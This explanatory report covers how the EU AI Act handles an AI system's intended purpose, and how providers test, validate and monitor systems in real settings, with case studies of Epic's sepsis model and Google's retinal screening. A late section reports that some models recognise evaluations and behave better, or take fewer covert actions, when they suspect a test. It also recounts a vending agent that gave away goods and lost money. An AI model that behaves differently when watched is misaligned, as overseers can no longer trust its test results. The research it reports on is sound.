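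The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As far as published reports show, they are also still a draft, so the wording of paragraph 12 may change. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, did not list the adoption of a final version among the newest developments.

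### When the duties begin

An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives providers more time to comply with the Act. The duties for systems on the Act's own list of uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray tool, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

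Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An office assistant released in 2026 could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties for years, even if its marketing would fail the test in paragraph 12.

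### How well staff classify their own systems

The Commission makes the provider responsible for classifying its own system, under the supervision of national authorities (paragraph 13). In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how employees without legal support handle this task. The researchers built a web tool that turned the Act's classification rules into a series of questions, and two legal experts checked its logic.

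All the participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. Eleven of them classified a real project while the researchers watched. The projects included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions and software to detect fights in train video. Another 67 employees then used the tool alone while it recorded which help buttons they clicked.

The observed participants answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose, function and context. They struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development. Several also confused purpose with misuse. When answering the tool's questions about prohibited practices, they considered how someone might abuse the system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong classification.

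Ten of the eleven answered a follow-up questionnaire, and half agreed that they felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question about whether other EU product laws require an independent assessment, which is the question the X-ray company would have to answer.

Participants rated access to an expert highly, but about 9% of the larger group opened an expert's contact details. They used definitions and worked examples much more. This supports the Commission's decision to include practical examples in its guidelines, which appeared after the researchers had collected their data.

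Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how many classifications were correct, so the study cannot show how often self-classification fails. The participants also came from one large company and used a tool designed to help them, so a small firm with only the text of the Act might do worse.

### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

Paragraph 14 of the guidelines is a warning to companies that did not build the system. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it:

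- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example of the third case. Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs. The company could then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. It is uncertain whether one employee acting against company rules would be enough to make the company a provider, since Article 3 defines a deployer as an organisation using a system "under its authority". The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

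The result also depends on how well Microsoft excluded recruitment. If all its materials consistently rule it out, the employer has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. If the exclusion fails under paragraph 12, recruitment was already part of the intended purpose, so Microsoft would remain the provider and the employer would have only a deployer's duties.

When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help its successor. Since the 2026 amendment, this means handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine companies that don't comply. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one.

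An effective disclaimer therefore keeps the original provider's own system out of the high-risk category and removes the provider's duty to help anyone who puts it there. The employer in the Copilot example would need to prove that the system is safe for recruitment, but would have no right under this provision to the information that would help it do so. That may discourage the employer from using the system. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the exclusion makes the use harder to assess.

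Article 25 is harder to apply to the X-ray tool. If the hospital starts sending unflagged patients home, it changes the purpose of a system that is already high-risk, so the third case does not apply. The second case requires a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change to the system, and the hospital has not altered the software. The hospital would probably remain a deployer, but it would still breach Article 26, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use.

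### A ban that does not depend on stated purpose

The 2026 amendment takes a different approach to AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned companies from releasing a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. The ban also covers a system with another intended purpose if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

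To satisfy this rule, a provider of a general image generator needs technical measures that reliably prevent such images, and it must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Forbidding the images in its terms is not enough. In the preamble to the amendment, the Council of the EU (2026) describes the requirement as limited to "reasonable and adequate" measures for systems with other purposes, so a single failure need not put the provider in breach. The ban covers deployers only if they use a system in order to produce the material.

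This rule better suits a product that can easily cause a serious harm its maker never intended. It works partly because lawmakers could describe the forbidden output precisely. A similar rule for bad medical advice would be harder to write, because the same answer may help one patient and harm another.

### Off-label use in US medical-device law

In US law, too, a medical device's intended use depends on more than its label. Under the FDA's 2021 rule, officials judge the manufacturer's intent from objective evidence, which can include labelling, advertising, statements by its representatives and the design of the device. If a salesperson told hospitals that unflagged patients could go home, the FDA could treat this as a new intended use, whatever the instructions said.

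The manufacturer's knowledge of how doctors use the device carries less weight. Under the 2021 rule, the FDA does not infer a new intended use solely because a manufacturer knows that doctors use an authorised device for it. The Commission's paragraph 12 is stricter towards providers of broadly marketed products, since a use they can foresee may become part of the intended purpose unless they exclude it.

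US law also gives doctors more freedom than Article 25 gives deployers. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not restrict a doctor's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition when treating a patient. A doctor who uses a device off-label, meaning outside its authorised use, may be negligent but does not become its manufacturer. The manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before promoting that use.

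The FDA can still act on predictable off-label use. When it clears a device because of its similarity to an existing one, it can require a label warning about an off-label use that is reasonably likely and could cause harm. In a 2022 letter, it similarly reminded doctors that brain-scan software already on the market was for triage only.

The freedom to use a device off-label assumes that a clinician weighs the risks for a particular patient. That assumption fits poorly with software that a hospital group applies to every patient. A night doctor may have good reasons to discharge one person early, but a rule that lets unflagged patients leave affects thousands of people whom nobody has considered individually. Off-label use is an even harder idea to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no narrow label to depart from.

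### Whether anyone can assess a general-purpose model

Khlaaf objects that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess. The objection follows from the usual definition of risk, also used in Article 3, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Both depend on who uses the model, for what, and what happens next, so an assessor can't estimate either without a defined operating envelope, meaning a fixed set of uses and conditions.

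Suppose a language model leaves out an important fact in 1% of its summaries. A company that uses it for 10,000 internal newsletters a month gets 100 faulty ones, which probably do little damage. A hospital that uses it for 10,000 discharge letters a month also gets 100 faulty ones. If one in 20 of those omits a medicine, five patients a month go home with incomplete instructions. The risk depends on the use as well as the error rate, and the error rate might be different for discharge letters.

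The developer can set a usage policy and test what the model can do, while each deployer specifies its own context and tests the model there. The AI Act follows a version of this division by placing separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties for the most capable models.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers who follow the Code always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They test models with tools and as part of larger systems, use independent evaluators, and restrict or withhold a model if the risk is unacceptable. Developers can do much of this without knowing their customers, because a model that can break into a company network is dangerous whether it is usually deployed by a bank or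 a school.

The reply therefore works well for dangers that come mainly from a model's capabilities. Developers can also fix some problems, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, more reliably than their customers can. But the reply does not justify a general claim that a model is safe. For harms like the missing medicine, Khlaaf is right that somebody has to assess the particular use, and under this division the deployer or the company that builds the product is responsible for doing so.

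### What each side does not know

Dividing the work also divides the information. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model developers usually have more technical expertise and resources, while those further down the chain understand the setting better. The discharge letters show what each might lack:

| Organisation | What it usually knows | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model, its test results and known failures | The hospital's records, its patients and what staff do with a letter |
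| Company that builds the letter-writing product | Its own prompts, tools and interface | How the next version of the model will behave, and how each hospital checks letters |
| Hospital | Its patients, staff and procedures | The training data, unpublished test results and failures at other hospitals |

The chain may include more organisations than these. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also includes fine-tuners, who train an existing model further. Each extra step is another point where information can be lost.

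The Act has rules for passing some of this information along the chain. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Certain deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and update the assessment when relevant elements change. According to Uuk, the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

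Supervision is divided too. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. The Council of the EU explains that deployers outside the group stay under national supervision, so the regulator that investigates the hospital may not be the one that oversees the model.

A contract also cannot provide information that nobody has, and a model developer cannot foresee every problem that will arise once a customer connects its own tools and data to the model. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that risk management for such systems has to continue during deployment. Drawing on US experience with software, they also warn that companies may push responsibility onto users who have little practical control.

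### Why agents strain the division of duties

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with limited supervision, make the problem worse. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries at release, a fairly stable level of risk and distinct human roles. An agent can choose its own steps and tools, so its provider struggles to state the context of use in advance.

One of their examples is an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude, which ran office vending machines. In the first trial, at Anthropic, it lost money by selling goods below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked for them. With better models and oversight tools, it did much better there. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where its stated purpose was the same, the improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

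An AI agent's freedom to choose its own steps undermines deployers' duty to follow the instructions for use, because instructions can cover the task a person assigns but not every step the agent may choose. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to help fill a vacancy, and it starts ranking the applicants. Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies to an organisation that changes a system's purpose, but nobody at the company decided to change it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's human oversight requirements also fit agents poorly, because people use agents to avoid supervising each step.

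The standards for provider testing have a similar weakness. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which presupposes a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is clearly correct.

These arguments rest on the text of the Act because the high-risk duties do not yet apply and no regulator has enforced them against an agent. Limiting the agent's permitted actions, as in the OCC's guide for bank examiners, would also avoid part of the problem, because an office agent cannot rank applicants if it has no access to their files.

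## Testing the assumptions before release

Each limit in the X-ray tool's description rests on an assumption, and the provider can test many of these assumptions before a hospital starts using the tool. Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it suits a particular use. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, only validation requires knowledge of the use case and its context. The provider can verify in its own office that the tool flags 90% of the urgent images in an archive, but it cannot validate the tool there, because the result also depends on the hospital's patients, machines and staff.

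### Which test suits which assumption

Most assumptions about a context of use belong to one of five kinds, and each calls for a different test.

| Assumption about | In the X-ray example | Test before release | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the population | Patients are adults referred by a family doctor | External validation with subgroup analysis | Groups too small to measure |
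| What the labels measure | "Urgent" in the training data means what the hospital means by it | Fresh labelling of a sample under the hospital's criteria | Cases on which experts disagree |
| How equipment and staff capture inputs | Patients stand in front of a fixed machine | Silent trial on live images | Changes in behaviour once staff see the output |
| How staff act on outputs | Nobody treats a missing flag as a sign of health | Field study | Rare events |
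| Whether test behaviour carries over to use | The tool performs on the ward as it did in the test | Repeated runs, and tests built from real use | Situations that nobody reproduced |

In an external validation, testers run the finished system, unchanged, on data from a place that contributed nothing to its development. The sample often has to be larger than people expect. If 2% of images are urgent, a test on 1,000 images includes about 20 urgent ones. A tool that flags 18 of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

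Subgroup analysis splits the same results by age, sex, machine or illness. Suppose the tool flags 180 of 200 urgent images, or 90%. That total could consist of 175 out of 190 patients without pacemakers and 5 out of 10 patients with them. The overall rate would not reveal the lower rate for patients with pacemakers, but ten patients are too few to confirm it, since their true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. It therefore makes sense to collect more images from patients with pacemakers.

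In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data at the hospital but staff do not see its output. The trial exposes missing data, unfamiliar machines and the real number of alerts per day, without putting patients at risk from a wrong alert. It also prevents the tool's output from changing the outcomes used to judge it. Once doctors act on a sepsis alert, for example, early treatment may prevent the illness and make a correct alert look false.

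A silent trial cannot show what staff do with the output. To learn that, researchers have to watch people use the system, which is slow and usually limits them to a few sites.

### Estimating performance when the inputs change

A provider can sometimes estimate performance at a new hospital from its existing test results. Let p be the distribution of cases in the test and q the distribution at the new hospital. For an image x with the correct answer y, the loss L(f(x), y) is the cost of the tool's output f(x). The expected loss at the new hospital is the average cost over the cases that occur there:

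R_q = Σ q(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

The provider has few or no labelled cases from q. But if the same image would have the same chance of being urgent at either place, only the mix of images differs. In that case q(x, y) equals p(x, y) multiplied by a weight, and the formula becomes

R_q = Σ p(x, y) × w(x) × L(f(x), y), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The provider multiplies the loss on each test image by its weight and averages the results, so images that are more common at the new hospital count for more.

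Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test images came from patients under 70, and the tool ranked 8% of these and 20% of the other 100 wrongly. Its overall error rate was 9.2%. At the new hospital, half the patients are 70 or over, so each image from a younger patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each image from an older patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. With these weights, the estimated error rate rises to 14%.

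That estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 equally weighted images, because 100 of the images carry half the total weight. A common measure, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives an effective sample size of about 360 images.

Statisticians can count the patients in each age group, but they can't write down the probability of a whole X-ray, so they train a second model to tell the two hospitals' images apart. If the two samples are the same size and this model gives an image probability c of coming from the new hospital, the image's weight is c / (1 − c).

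Reweighting fails in several situations:

- **The test contains no such cases.** If there were no children in it, p(x) is zero for their images and the weight is undefined. The provider has to collect new data.
- **The right answer has changed.** If the new hospital calls smaller nodules urgent, the old labels are wrong for it, however the provider weights them.
- **The weights leave out something that matters.** Weighting by age does not correct for a different make of scanner.
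- **The cost of an error has changed.** A missed urgent image is worse where no radiologist reads the queue at night, so the provider needs a different loss function.

### When the condition becomes rarer

The formula's main assumption fails when a disease is more common in one clinic than in another. The same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in the clinic where more patients have cancer, so the chance that a given image is urgent differs between the two clinics.

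Take the X-ray tool with its 90% sensitivity (the share of urgent images it flags) and 90% specificity (the share of other images it leaves unflagged). This time count every urgent finding, not only lung cancer. The share of flags that are correct is

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For 1,000 patients at an emergency department and at a family-doctor service, the results might be:

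| | 20% urgent | 2% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent images | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 16% |
| Urgent images among those without a flag | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |

Accuracy is 90% in both columns, so the family-doctor service could not tell from accuracy alone that five flags in six would be false. The last row shows that a missing flag, by contrast, is more reassuring where disease is rare, so the night doctor could be more tempted to mistake it for a clean result.

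Here the provider should weight each case by its answer instead of its image, using w(y) = q(y) / p(y). Each urgent case gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1, and every other case gets 0.98 / 0.80, or 1.225. These weights turn the 180 correct flags in the first column into 18 and the 80 false flags into 98, which matches the second column.

This version has its own assumption, that urgent images look alike at both places. That assumption may well be false, since a service that finds cancers earlier will see smaller ones, which are harder to detect. In that case sensitivity falls along with prevalence, and measuring the drop in sensitivity requires new labelled images.

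### Drawing tests from a model of the operating conditions

If the provider knows how often each condition will occur, it can build a test with the same proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why this matters with a system that tells dogs from cats and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One competent tester chooses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another chooses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

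Wiesbrock argues that a test set for machine learning must be representative as well as complete. Established methods for testing conventional software try to cover combinations of conditions with as few tests as possible. Tests chosen this way can find faults, but their failure rate has no fixed relation to the failure rate in use.

Wiesbrock's method starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things a system may meet and their attributes. For a driverless train, this includes tracks, signals, weather and road crossings. The method then proceeds in four steps:

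1. Experts state how often each value occurs on its own, such as the share of days with snow.
2. They describe how conditions depend on each other, such as temperature on season, as functions.
3. Algorithms combine the two into a Bayesian network, which gives a probability for every combination.
4. Testers draw cases at random from the network and stop once they have enough to support a chosen quality target at a chosen level of confidence.

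The second and third steps save a great deal of work. The X-ray table has eight attributes. With four possible values for each, experts would have to fill in 65,536 combinations, but only 32 separate frequencies. When someone adds a value, the algorithms recalculate the rest.

Random drawing also lets a tester calculate how many cases are enough. If a system makes no errors in 299 cases drawn this way, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate in use is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 cases without an error.

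However, a proportional sample covers rare dangers poorly. If fog with a person on the track occurs in one situation in 1,000, a set of 299 tests will probably not include it. Testers can sample such cases more often than they occur and then reduce their weight with the reweighting formula. They also need separate evidence that the experts' frequency estimates are right, because an error in the estimated frequency of fog makes the final figure wrong too.

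### Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages organs and can be fatal. Early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company that supplies hospitals with patient record software, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, often before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported such a test in their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%.

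Wong and colleagues measured discrimination with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At the alert threshold they studied, the results were:

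| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases the model caught | 843 of 2,552 | 33% |
| Sepsis cases it missed | 1,709 of 2,552 | 67% |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 | 18% |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 843 of 6,971 | 12% |
| Sepsis cases it caught in which doctors had not given timely antibiotics | 183 of 2,552 | 7% |

The last row is the most informative because it counts the patients whose care an alert could have changed. Doctors had already acted in most of the other cases the model caught.

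Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before deployment. The objection is fair for the table, because a different threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alerts. But changing the threshold does not affect the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk and was lower at Michigan than Epic had reported. A lower rate of sepsis does not explain the gap either, because the AUC does not depend directly on how common a condition is.

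The labels are one plausible reason. Epic defined sepsis for the first version largely through billing codes, which record what doctors diagnosed and charged for, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. A model that learns from billing codes may partly learn to recognise patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

Further work at Michigan in 2024 supported this suspicion. The model's AUC was 0.87 when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, including those after sepsis had begun. It was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to about chance when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, which usually indicates that the doctor suspects sepsis. A test that does not control for when scores are recorded can therefore credit a model with detecting cases that doctors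 already suspected.

Results also varied widely between hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first model, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of this spread may come from differences in method. Many researchers judge each patient by a single summary, such as the highest score of the stay, whereas a nurse receives each alert separately. At Michigan, one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis at some point. If doctors had reassessed patients at every high score, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis within the next four hours.

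Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same coefficients at every hospital, while the second is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a current clinical definition, Sepsis-3. The redesign thus addressed both the patient population and the sepsis labels used in training.

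The change seems to have helped. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, where the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But performance still differed considerably between institutions, many alerts were false, and the alert burden was high. The researchers advised hospitals to validate the model locally and find ways to silence alerts. A model can have a good AUC and still have all these problems, so the review *Transforming sepsis management* recommends also reporting sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct at the thresholds clinics will use.

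### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

Epic's model failed an external validation. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, had been about as accurate as specialists in such tests, but problems appeared when nurses began to use it.

Thailand screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, but has few eye specialists. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a specialist, and results could take weeks. Google's deep learning system could assess an image on the spot. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the system in use and interviewed staff at 11 clinics between November 2018 and August 2019.

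**Image quality.** As a safeguard, the developers had designed the system to reject images too poor for a reliable result. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses could see usable detail in some of the rejected images and found the rejections frustrating. A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist, even if the eye was healthy.

Retinal photographs come out best when patients sit in a dark room, because their pupils widen. Only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. At the others, nurses worked in ordinary rooms with the lights on, sometimes because other staff shared the space.

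**Connectivity.** The system ran on remote servers, and at clinics with slow connections an image could take 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which kept patients and nurses waiting. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

An immediate result could lead to an immediate referral to a distant hospital, at the patient's expense. Because the clinics were taking part in a study, nurses also had to explain the research and obtain consent. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining because they feared a referral would cause needless hardship.

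Testing on a large set of archived photographs could have revealed the lighting problem, but only if the set included the poor images that clinics normally throw away. It could not have revealed the slow uploads or the cost of travel. Running the system silently for a few weeks would have exposed both the rejection rate and the slow connections. To find the consent and travel problems, someone had to watch and ask questions.

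The field study covered only 11 clinics, some of the burden came from the research procedure, and the study did not measure whether patients' eyesight benefited. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) also complicates the field study's findings. It reports on 7,651 patients recruited at nine Thai sites from December 2018 onwards. For sight-threatening disease, the system was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of cases, compared with 93.5% and 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images.

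Recruitment for the two studies overlapped, so the second does not show that Google fixed the system after the first. The assumption about accuracy largely held in Thailand, but several assumptions about rooms, networks and patients' journeys did not. A provider that had tested only accuracy would have been unprepared for the clinics.

### Whether behaviour in tests carries over

The X-ray tool gives the same score each time it processes the same image, but an agent built on a language model may give different results when it repeats a task. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers repeated each task five times, reworded instructions without changing their meaning, altered data formats and simulated technical faults.

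Agents often produced different results when given the same task. They handled real technical faults fairly well, but rewording a request could make them fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and newer models may behave differently.

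An average score hides this inconsistency. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of attempts. One always solves the same 70% of tasks, so its deployer can identify the rest and give them to people. The other has a 70% chance on every task, so it will complete a given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time, and its deployer cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail.

Errors in the test can also mislead. The Princeton researchers found mistakes in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. An agent looked overconfident when the key wrongly marked its correct answer as a failure. Almost every agent's predictability score improved after the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

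A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Models did better on agent transcripts than on ordinary chats.

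Some models can recognise a test when asked, and other evidence from 2025 suggests that this recognition can change how they behave. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in about 13% of transcripts that it might be undergoing a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research likewise found, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned a test.

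These figures describe models more than a year old, and a model's remarks are an imperfect guide to what it has detected. Even so, the figures make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Reweighting cannot fix this, because if a model could always tell tests from real use, the two would not overlap and the weights would be undefined.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise as tests by building them from real requests, with personal details removed, and by replaying whole tasks with realistic files and tools. They can also compare how often a behaviour occurs in tests and after release, although by then some users will already have encountered any problem this reveals.

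### Combining the tests in NIST's TEVV-Athlon

A team still has to decide which tests to run and what would count as a satisfactory result. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, released as a draft in August 2026, describes a method for doing this. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation designs its own assessment around its objectives. It puts systems through "Events", using "Tools", to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure.

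Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. The hospital group could apply them to the X-ray tool as follows:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The group states its objective, which is that patients with urgent findings should reach a doctor sooner and nobody should go home on the strength of a missing flag.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure, such as missed urgent images, false flags per day, waiting times and early discharges. It then plans an external validation, a silent trial and a month of observation on one ward.
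3. **Apply and measure.** It runs all three and records the conditions of each, including the machines and the staff on duty.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It compares the results. If the tool flags 90% of urgent images in the validation and 75% in the silent trial, the group looks for the cause before it calculates any average.

Averaging the two figures in the fourth stage would give 82.5%, which looks respectable but describes neither setting. At this point, Marks suggests asking what the team wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions affected them and what it left untested.

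The draft has no standard list of tests or universal pass mark. Marks approves of this flexibility, and reports that NIST warns of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. But a provider eager to sell can define an objective that its product already meets, and buyers will find it hard to compare assessments that different organisations designed. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

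Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe an earlier layered assessment by NIST, the pilot of a programme called ARIA, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks included planning meals and discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. Testers examined each application through model testing, red teaming (deliberately trying to make it fail) and field testing with ordinary users. NIST (2025) combined the scores in "measurement trees", which let a reader trace a summary figure back to its parts. Seven applications are too few to establish how well a model test predicts the result of a field test, which a developer on a small budget would most want to know.

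### Deciding whether a remaining mismatch is acceptable

Testing usually leaves some mismatch between a system and its setting. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called context alignment for judging that mismatch. The procedure is meant for robots that continue to learn after release, but most of it applies equally well to the X-ray tool.

The developers first document what the system can do and what they do not know about it. Experts on the setting then list the mismatches that could occur and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. This group may include practitioners, regulators, social scientists and ethicists as well as specialists in the field. They conclude either that the remaining risk is acceptable, that it is unacceptable and the system is not used in that setting, or that it could become acceptable if reduced.

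Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions for accepting a risk, even an unavoidable one. First, there must be credible limits to the harm, taking into account how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage is reversible. Second, the decision must be justified to the public, including who bears the risk and who had the power to accept it. Third, the group must be able to revise its judgement.

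For the fifth hospital in the X-ray example, a group might decide:

| Mismatch | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Half the patients are 70 or over | Estimated error rate of 14% instead of 9.2% | Acceptable if a radiologist reads every image within three days |
| Patients lie down for portable machines | None | Could become acceptable after an external validation on such images |
| No radiologist works at night | Doctors elsewhere have misread a missing flag | Could become acceptable if the hospital hides the flags at night |
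| Some patients are children | None, and a missed finding could be fatal | Unacceptable; the tool must not rank their images |

When a risk could be made acceptable, the group can change either the surroundings or the system. Hiding the flags at night changes the surroundings, an approach van Lier and colleagues call enveloping. They would allow it only if the system is the preferred option for the job and the job is valuable in that setting. Otherwise staff and patients have to accommodate a product that does the job worse than people would, and the developers should improve the system instead. For example, the Thai clinics could have darkened their rooms, but a nurse with no spare room might reasonably have asked Google for a system that tolerated dimmer photographs.

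The procedure has no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and no rule for settling disagreements within the group. Van Lier and colleagues accept that the experts will miss some mismatches, and they report no trial of the method. The result also depends on who chooses the group's members. A group that the provider appoints may accept the 14% error rate more readily than a group that includes older patients, who would bear most of the additional errors.

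## Detecting inputs and settings outside the intended conditions

Tests before release cannot stop a child's X-ray from entering the queue a year later, so the system also needs a way to detect such an image when it arrives. A runtime monitor is a component that checks, while a system is running, whether people can rely on the system's output.

A monitor can compare an input with the conditions the provider wrote down or with what the model has learned, and the two comparisons may give different results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the design conditions, while a rare European sign is inside them, but the model may not have learned the rare sign because few training images show it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the training data cover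 if engineers chose the training settings only to maximise the overall score.

A rule about the country would catch only the Chinese sign. Comparing inputs with the training data might also catch the rare European sign, but finding the gap in the model requires checking the model itself.

### What each kind of monitor reads

Dario and colleagues classify runtime monitors by the threat they address and the information they use.

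| Monitor | What it reads | How it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Other sensors and records, sometimes the input | Rules that people wrote | Failures within the rules, and conditions nobody measures |
| Out-of-distribution | The input alone, before the model runs | Comparison with the training data | Familiar inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Out-of-model-scope | The model's internal values or output | Signs that usually accompany errors | Errors that look like normal operation |

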